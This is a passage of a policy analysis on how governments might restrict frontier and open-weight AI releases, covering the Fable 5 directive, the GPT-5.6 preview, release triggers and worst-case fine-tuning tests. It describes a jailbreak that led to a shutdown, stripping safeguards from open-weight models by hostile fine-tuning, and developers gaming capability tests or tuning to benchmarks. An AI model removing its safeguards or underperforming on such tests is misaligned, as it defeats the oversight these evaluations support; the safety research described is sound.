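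Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed that the directive exceeded the government's powers under export control law and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit produced no ruling on whether the directive was lawful. Spencer Fane represented Legion, which may have influenced the law firm's criticism of the government.

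### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 before the model was on sale. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The officials made a request rather than issuing a licence order like the one Anthropic had received.

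On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government, but journalists reported that officials had a stronger role. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the government had to clear customers first, and SAN (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reported that the government was "approving access customer by customer". SAN also reported that Lutnick had personally pressed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to get other agencies to sign off on even this limited launch.

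Officials worried about the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI believed that Sol, the strongest version, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and rated it below the "critical" level in its own safety policy. It had been showing the model to the government for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected officials to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complained that the arrangement kept the model from cyber defenders and others who needed it, but accepted these terms as the quickest way to a general launch.

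Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government cleared the model in early July, after CAISI tested it and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the public launch date as 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### What discretion costs

Both companies had worked with the government before release, and the outcome surprised both of them. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but a different part of the government restricted it three days after it went on sale. Customers faced the same uncertainty. Spencer Fane now advises businesses to write contracts that account for the government ordering a model's withdrawal, and perhaps to require their suppliers to have a substitute ready. The lack of a rule burdens every business that follows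 this advice, even if the government never shuts down another model.

Officials who choose which customers get a model can also favour some of them. The companies on an approved list can use a better model for weeks before their competitors. SmarterX quotes the commentator Roetzer, who worries that people who control the timing of a release could trade on what they know, though he offers no evidence that anyone did so in June. Favouritism is hard to disprove when officials publish no criteria. Anthropic had been in court with the Defense Department since March, and SAN reports that a judge had found Anthropic likely to win its claim that the department was retaliating against it. Outsiders cannot tell whether that dispute affected the June directive. A published test that Fable 5 and its competitors all had to pass would have made this much easier to check.

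A company also has little power to refuse officials who can decide its case however they like. While its best products were offline or restricted, Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, advance copies of its threat reports, a share of its computing power and staff to help with testing. Some of these promises may make the public safer, and Anthropic says they build on nearly two years of cooperation, but it made them to officials who could keep its models off the market. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary scheme. Companies can also press officials, and a firm with a friend in the White House may get a decision that an unknown start-up would not.

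The next developer can learn little from either case. Lutnick made his demands in a private letter, which became public because Bloomberg obtained a copy. When he lifted the controls, he reserved the right to restore them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but Spencer Fane points out that he gave no criteria for doing so and no way to appeal. Courts also decide case by case, but judges publish their reasons, and over many cases those reasons can make a vague standard almost as predictable as a rule. A developer that studied the Fable 5 case would know that a jailbreak can lead to a shutdown, but not how serious the jailbreak has to be.

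Critics objected to governing this way. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called the result "our new ad hoc licensing regime". He also thought the strongest models needed more regulation than weaker ones, and noted that American companies making models comparable to Chinese ones could still largely do as they pleased.

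### What discretion buys

Officials with discretion can respond to facts that no drafter foresaw. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a rule based only on what the model can do would have treated them alike. Lutnick had the discretion to bring back Mythos 5 first, even though it has fewer safeguards, because he could limit it to organisations his department had accepted. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards but was meant for everyone, and it came back after Anthropic had trained the new classifier.

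Officials with discretion can also act quickly. Suppose the Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that gave anyone the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A government that had to draft a rule, publish it and consult on it before acting might have left banks and hospitals exposed for months. The officials who read the Amazon report in June could not be sure how serious the problem was, and they could reverse a shutdown more easily than a wave of attacks. That is a reason to act quickly on a suspicion, but not to withhold the evidence from Anthropic, which could have tested the claim sooner if it had known what the claim was.

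Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to write more rules for frontier models. His view is reasonable if the rules would soon be out of date. A government can also keep some discretion for emergencies and use rules for everything else.

### What a rule written beforehand would have changed

On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had relied on, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and who would decide. Anyone drafting a general rule would have had to answer most of these questions before June, for every developer.

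Considering what other models can do might have changed the outcome. If the rule had applied only to jailbreaks that unlock abilities people cannot get elsewhere, Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. Few governments would knowingly adopt a rule that applied to any jailbreak, because it would have taken Fable 5 offline, and its competitors too if Anthropic is right that every safeguard in the industry has some weakness of this kind.

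A rule could also have given developers time to make repairs. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days, so a 30-day repair period would have avoided the shutdown. A month would be far too long for a jailbreak that criminals were already using to attack a power grid, so the rule would have to sort jailbreaks by severity. In June there was no agreed way to do this. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily people can find them. It is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, all of which would benefit from lenient scoring.

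Consultation would probably have exposed the nationality problem as well, because AI companies could have told the department whether they could identify foreign users in real time. The drafters could then have required companies to build a nationality check, or limited access to approved organisations from the start. Either rule would have spared some American customers an 18-day shutdown that the directive did not require.

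A 30-day review might not have brought GPT-5.6 to the public any sooner. If OpenAI's month of previews had counted towards the 30 days, the company could have launched to everyone on 26 June. If the 30 days had started with formal testing, the launch could have come later than 9 July. In either case, OpenAI could have told its customers the launch date, and officials would not have needed to approve those customers one by one.

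All of this assumes the government would have followed its own rule. The executive order of 2 June disclaimed mandatory licensing, and ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence under a different law. A rule makes decisions more predictable only if it also limits the other powers officials could use, or at least specifies when they may use them.

The case for a rule gets stronger as more models raise the same question. That question came up twice in June, and Anthropic expected more models with powerful hacking abilities within months. Officials would also need to settle it earlier for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas Lutnick could restrict Fable 5 after its launch and then change his mind. Without a rule, a developer that plans to publish weights must either ask officials what they want or publish and hope they do not object.

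## What should trigger an exception

A rule that restricts only some models needs a trigger, so that developers can tell before a release whether the rule covers their model. There are four main candidates.

| Trigger | What someone measures | Example of a rule | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of calculations in training | Restrict models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | The developer, and outsiders if it discloses enough |
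| Absolute capability | What the model can do | Restrict models that can take over a simulated company network unaided | Anyone with the test and access to the model |
| Relative position | The gap between two models' scores | Restrict models more than 3 points ahead of the best open-weight model | Anyone who can test both models in the same way |
| Marginal risk | The harm a release would add | Restrict models that would significantly increase successful cyberattacks | Someone who also knows what attackers can already do |

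### Training compute

A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text by the number of fragments it learns from, then by six. A model that uses 30 billion weights per fragment and learns from 20 trillion fragments needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

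Outsiders often cannot check the figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes estimates for many open-weight models, but it has none for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative".

Compute triggers become outdated quickly because developers keep learning to train more capable models with the same number of operations. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took just over a quarter as many and scores 148. A limit of 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would cover GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5.

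A developer can also improve a model without repeating the expensive first stage of training. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage that refines the base model. A trigger that counted only the first stage would treat the two models as identical. Distillation creates a similar gap, because a company that copies a stronger model's answers does not pay for the computing that produced that model.

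Small specialised models can be dangerous too. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended considering sufficiently capable biological design tools regardless of their size. Compute is therefore a better basis for deciding which general-purpose models to test than for deciding which to restrict. Tse and colleagues propose that developers retest a model after any material change to its data, post-training, design or tools, which would catch a case like GLM-5.3.

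### Absolute capability

An absolute trigger applies when a model can do a specified thing, regardless of what other models can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a suitable test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. A rule restricting models that can complete both would have applied to Mythos Preview but not to GLM-5.2.

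A rule based on tested capabilities is easy to understand and fairly easy to apply. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) points out that testing a capability is simpler than estimating how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. However, a test shows only the least that a model can do, because someone with better tools may get more out of it. Models also have uneven abilities. A model that stalls halfway through a long cyberattack might still be excellent at finding unknown software flaws, which could be all that a skilled criminal needs.

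AISI's simulated networks have no staff or software defending them, so a model that completes the attack might still fail against a well-defended company. Caputo and colleagues would prefer to sort models by expected harm where possible. In their illustration, society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance. They think this could work for hacking, because organisations already report attacks and small harms will probably appear before large ones. For risks such as loss of control, the estimates may be too uncertain to use. They would then rely on detailed scenarios, or on capability tests if scenarios also fail.

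A developer can game an absolute trigger by testing half-heartedly, or by stopping at 79% when the limit is 80%. The trigger can also become too strict over time if banks and hospitals improve their defences, or too lax if criminals build better tools around existing models.

### Position relative to other models

A relative trigger compares a new model with the frontier or with the best open-weight model. Tse and colleagues want this comparison to decide how much scrutiny a release gets, with the most intensive testing and an outside audit for an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones, standard tests for one that matches them, and simpler checks for one well below them. This spares most developers a heavy burden and adjusts automatically as models improve.

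The rule has to specify which models count as part of the frontier. Mythos 5 is available only to approved organisations. If it counts, a developer could publish a slightly weaker model and describe it as below the frontier, even though it would give the public abilities that only those organisations had before.

Developers can also cite whichever test result suits them, such as a high score to attract customers or a weaker one to avoid a restriction. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, which put it ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on hacking overall.

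Open-weight models tend to look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. It suggests that developers of open models may have trained on public test questions or tuned their models to the tests. Part of the difference between public and private results could be an artefact, because private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly.

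### Marginal risk

Of the four triggers, marginal risk is the closest to what a regulator wants to know, which is how much harm it would prevent by withholding a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divided the assessment into six steps. For hacking, an assessor would:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
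2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models, given search engines, ordinary hacking tools and closed models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

One review checked published studies of misuse against a set of steps for assessing risk and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. NTIA also considered added risk in July 2024, when it advised the US government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them. It wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks grew. NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. It described the added risk from hacking as uncertain.

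By 2025, however, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people make such weapons. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. These developments weaken NTIA's factual findings but are compatible with its advice, which allowed for restrictions if the evidence changed.

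The baseline has also changed since NTIA could compare a model with a web search, because an assessor in late 2026 has to consider other downloadable models as well. AISI and CAISI jointly tested one, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A new model could therefore be much more useful to a criminal than the internet and still add little to what Kimi K3 offers.

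Two models with the same abilities can also add different amounts of risk. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro could solve every time. At list prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. On the same budget, a criminal could attempt about 45 times as many of these tasks with DeepSeek, and could run it without a company monitoring its use.

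A developer can make a model's marginal risk look small by comparing the model with the strongest closed service and ignoring that service's safeguards, while a regulator can make the risk look large by comparing the model with a web search. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. When the evidence is this poor, the decision depends heavily on who has the burden of proof.

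### The rising baseline

Under a relative or marginal trigger, every release makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores up to 3 points more than the best open-weight model on a hacking test, and the best one scores 50. The first new model can score 53 and the second 56. After ten releases, the best open-weight model can score 80, although no release added more than 3 points. If any model above 70 could help a criminal shut down a hospital, the seventh release would cross that line with a score of 71, and the rule would still allow it.

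Open-weight models have improved in small steps. The best open-weight score on Epoch's index rose from 142.2 in May 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, and each new record beat the last by less than 4 points. A rule that allowed 4-point steps would have stopped none of these models, even though the total gain was 9.4 points. Epoch describes an 8-point gap as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

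The scores are also too imprecise for such small steps. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The gap between two models may be more certain than either score, since some errors affect both, but a regulator would still struggle to prove that a model was 5 points ahead rather than 3.

A limit tied to closed models has the same weakness. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If developers could publish any model at least 8 points below the frontier, the limit on open-weight models would rise at the same rate, whether or not society's defences kept up.

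Supporters of openness can reply that the baseline really has risen, and that once anyone can download a model that scores 77, withholding one that scores 80 prevents little harm. This is a sound argument for a developer considering one model, but a regulator can consider the whole series and could have required a review before the total increase passed 10 points. It would measure the increase from a fixed starting point, such as the best open-weight model on 1 January 2026, and move that point only after checking that defences had improved. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative increase should change their thresholds.

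### Why open weights may need a lower trigger

A capability that is acceptable in a closed service can be too dangerous in a published model. Tse and colleagues explain the difference with four dimensions in the framework they wrote for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

The first trigger is the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and who oversees them. Only the developer of a closed service has much control over this environment.

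The second is the threat source, meaning whoever or whatever might cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources similar to an AI company's. Publishing the weights gives the model to all of them, and ordinary users can download versions whose safeguards a professional team has removed. Customers of closed services can also sometimes override the safeguards through the company's own fine-tuning service.

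The third is the enabling capability, the ability that makes the harm possible. For a closed service, testers can assess the product as customers receive it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, they have to consider the most a skilled team could get from it after further training. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model of DNA, people had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models, so the difference between the open and closed triggers may need to grow as models get larger.

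The last dimension, societal resilience, is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. Open weights can improve resilience by giving defenders a model they can adapt. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos replies that this is overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

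A hypothetical example shows how these dimensions affect the trigger. Suppose a model with a score of 50 would cause 100 units of harm a year if everyone could use it without safeguards, and the harm doubles with every 10 points. If society accepts up to 100 units a year, an open-weight model reaches the limit at a score of 50. A closed service that prevents three-quarters of the harm reaches it at 70, because it reduces 400 units of potential harm to 100. Better defences that halved the harm from both would raise the trigger scores to 60 and 80.

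The 20-point difference depends on how well the closed service's safeguards work. If the safeguards prevented only half of the harm and society's defences had not improved, the closed model's limit would be 60. A company that wants a higher trigger for its closed service should therefore have to show that its safeguards work.

Tse and colleagues recommend a single overall judgement, without attaching numbers to the four dimensions. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. This approach reflects how the dimensions interact, but two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could usually find a reason to publish.

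### How far open-weight models trail

A developer prevents less harm by withholding a model if someone else will soon publish an equivalent. Researchers usually estimate how soon that will happen from the lag between open and closed models.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
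| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026, cited by Tom's Hardware | General ability | 3–6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

Epoch's October 2026 figure is the latest measurement and covers only hacking, although Tom's Hardware reported it as a gap in "intelligence". Tom's Hardware also forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and defences against distillation.

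AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and one released almost 7 months earlier on the simulated networks. AISI considers the second result weaker because there are fewer networks than tasks. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by its own tests. Epoch's later figure does not prove that the gap has widened again, because Epoch used different tests and a different model.

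When models are improving quickly, open-weight models can be only a short time behind closed ones and still be much less capable. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

These figures also measure only past gaps. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of o1-preview's benchmark results 4.3 months after OpenAI released that model, but that does not show when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

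The lag of open models behind closed ones is most relevant to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic that is considering whether to publish its best weights. A company that already competes with other open-weight developers may have much less time before another open model catches up. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best open-weight score on Epoch's index in December 2025, and Kimi K2.5 passed it eight weeks later.

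### When rivals will publish anyway

In the earlier worked example, publishing immediately was worth 10 units and testing first was worth about 18. Now suppose that rivals will soon publish equivalent models, so that only a third of the 1,000 units of harm is attributable to this developer's release. Publishing now is worth:

30 − (0.02 × 333) ≈ 23

Testing first is worth:

25 × 0.886 − (0.004 × 333) ≈ 21

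The developer should now publish without testing. A competitor's plans have reversed the decision, although the model is exactly as dangerous as before.

This calculation reduces the harm but leaves the benefit at 30 units. If users can soon download an equivalent model from someone else, this release also adds less benefit. If the benefit falls to a third too, publishing now is worth about 3 units and testing first about 6, so the developer should test after all. Publishing now is better only if the release still adds more than about 20 of the original 30 units. That might be true of a model that works unusually well in a neglected language, but probably not of a near copy of a rival's model.

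Each developer can also use the others as an excuse to discount the harm from its own release. Suppose three companies have similar models, and each counts only a third of the harm because it expects the other two to publish. All three publish without testing, and together they cause all of the expected harm. A regulator whose rule binds all three should count all of that harm, subtracting only what would come from developers outside its control, such as companies in another country.

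A trigger based on rival models has to specify which models count. Anyone can verify that a model is available to download, but almost any developer can claim that a competitor is about to release one. A cautious rule would count only published models, while a more permissive one might accept strong evidence of an imminent release. The cautious rule will sometimes delay a model for a few weeks until a rival releases its own and the delay no longer serves a purpose.

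### Whether defenders can use the delay

Even if a rival will publish in a few months, defenders can use the time to repair their systems. AISI describes the lag as a "preparation time" for people who have access to the best closed models. During its two-month test, the developer in the example could let software companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products, which would also reduce the harm from rivals' models. With benefits still at 30 units and a third of the harm due to this release, testing first would again be better if the repairs prevented about 17% of the harm from all the equivalent models.

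Project Glasswing suggests that a company that controls its own code can make many such repairs given a few weeks' notice. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the project began, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Volunteers who maintain free software had more trouble. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes, but acknowledged that the project was adding to an already overloaded system.

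Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public records almost five months into Project Glasswing. The detailed ledger listed 26,153 findings and 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed. The findings included minor and unconfirmed flaws, and only about 2,500 had been reported to maintainers. Maintainers had therefore fixed roughly 8% of the flaws reported to them, or 17% if the dashboard was right. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's own records. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had earlier objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims because the company would not release the details.

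These figures don't measure how much harm the repairs prevented. One fix in a program that runs on millions of computers may prevent more harm than a hundred fixes elsewhere, so 17% of the flaws may not account for 17% of the harm. The records do suggest that finding flaws is no longer the main obstacle. A developer that wants credit for a delay could pay people to check its reports and write fixes, since another month of discoveries would mostly add to the backlog.

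A fix protects people only after they install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Defenders therefore need enough time to distribute fixes as well as write them.

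## Testing whether a model meets the trigger

Unless a rule's trigger is training compute, somebody has to test the model before its developer publishes the weights. The test has to measure what the model could do after other people modify it, which can be very different from how it behaves as released.

OpenAI measured this difference in 2025, while preparing to release its open-weight gpt-oss models. One test required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version meant for release refused and scored zero. OpenAI also trained a copy to comply and to perform better at biology, and that copy scored above the company's approximate baseline for human experts. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss gets the version that refuses, but can try to train a similar copy.

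*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study behind these results, points out that other developers had estimated the harm from their open-weight models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but much less useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow publication, because the refusals may not last. In August 2026 The Next Web reported on an evaluation that put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the best closed models on capability and far behind them on safety. Better refusals would have improved the safety result without making the weights much safer to publish.

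A company that sells fine-tuning for a closed model should run the same kind of test. Gomes notes that researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it.

### How a worst-case test works

The developer first decides what kind of attacker to imitate. It trains a copy of the model to be as useful as possible to that attacker, then gives the copy tasks from the risk area, such as biology or hacking. Depending on the trigger, the developer compares the copy's scores with either a fixed limit or the scores of models that people can already use. The copy may be more dangerous than anything the developer sells, so the developer has to keep it secure.

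Whether a model meets the trigger can depend on which attacker the developer assumes. A model might be little use to a student with a rented computer and a free weekend, but very useful to a funded team with a year to work. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, and proposes that they specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer that chose its attacker after seeing the scores could pick one who makes the model look safe. Medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial for a similar reason.

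### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker and applied OpenAI's best training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

The researchers tested gpt-oss on biology and hacking. OpenAI's safety policy also tracks whether a model can improve itself, but they didn't test this because gpt-oss was not close to the policy's "High" level for self-improvement and extra training was unlikely to change that. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

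The team trained one copy of gpt-oss on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. They compared the biology copy with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. They used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. They compared the hacking copy only with o3.

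The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of four benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. But on most of the benchmarks, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached without the extra training. The copy was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The extra training barely improved hacking. The copy scored below o3 on the professional-level puzzles, and no model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live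 network probably could not.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the specially trained versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests. OpenAI made the release decision internally. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training.

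Wallace and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. They had little training data for some skills and gave the copies only simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison exaggerates the risk gpt-oss added. The study is therefore better evidence that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download than that it was below High. The comparison is still imprecise because some scores were uncertain by several points and most of the benchmarks tested harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack.

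### Safeguards that survive further training

A developer may argue that its model is safe to publish because the weights contain a durable safeguard. Worst-case tests can check this claim, and most safeguards fail them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights.

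In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered biology relevant to weapons out of some models' training data. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and, in the strictest version, removed all of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

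The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted hostile fine-tuning on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million fragments of text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary text quickly undid those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Filtering might therefore also prevent some accidental loss of safeguards when a business adapts a model for harmless work.

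However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could answer questions about the missing biology. A second safeguard made this harder, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. They note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This is less reassuring if the model can combine hundreds of passages that a novice would not understand.

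O'Brien and colleagues also accept that 10,000 steps is not many, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The document collection they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It removed harmful material and cut several biology collections by about half, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. This result may be compatible with the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because half a collection still leaves a lot to learn from, and gpt-oss is much larger than the models in that paper. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have not yet established which training material produces which capabilities. A developer that relies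 on filtering should therefore have to test the finished model, not just describe the filter.

### Tests of newer models

Tse and colleagues consider worst-case testing necessary before any frontier open-weight release. They describe how Z.ai let approved security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before widening access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. DeepSeek's new policy requires the company to test some of its stronger models without safeguards before publishing them, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to independently assess one version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia published the assessment on 25 November 2026, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

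Governments also test open-weight models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. This figure combines results from many benchmarks, so it cannot show whether a hostile team could train the model past a limit in a particular field.

The choice of benchmark can also reverse a comparison, as it did for GLM-5.3. CAISI tested another open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on two hacking benchmarks. It scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench, where gpt-oss scored 42.2, but 40.0 on Cybench, where gpt-oss scored 49.5. A rule that restricted any model more than 3 points ahead of gpt-oss would apply to Kimi K2 Thinking if the test were CVE-Bench, but not if it were Cybench.

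### Test scores and real laboratories

A model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The core series of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

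The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four participants in that group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

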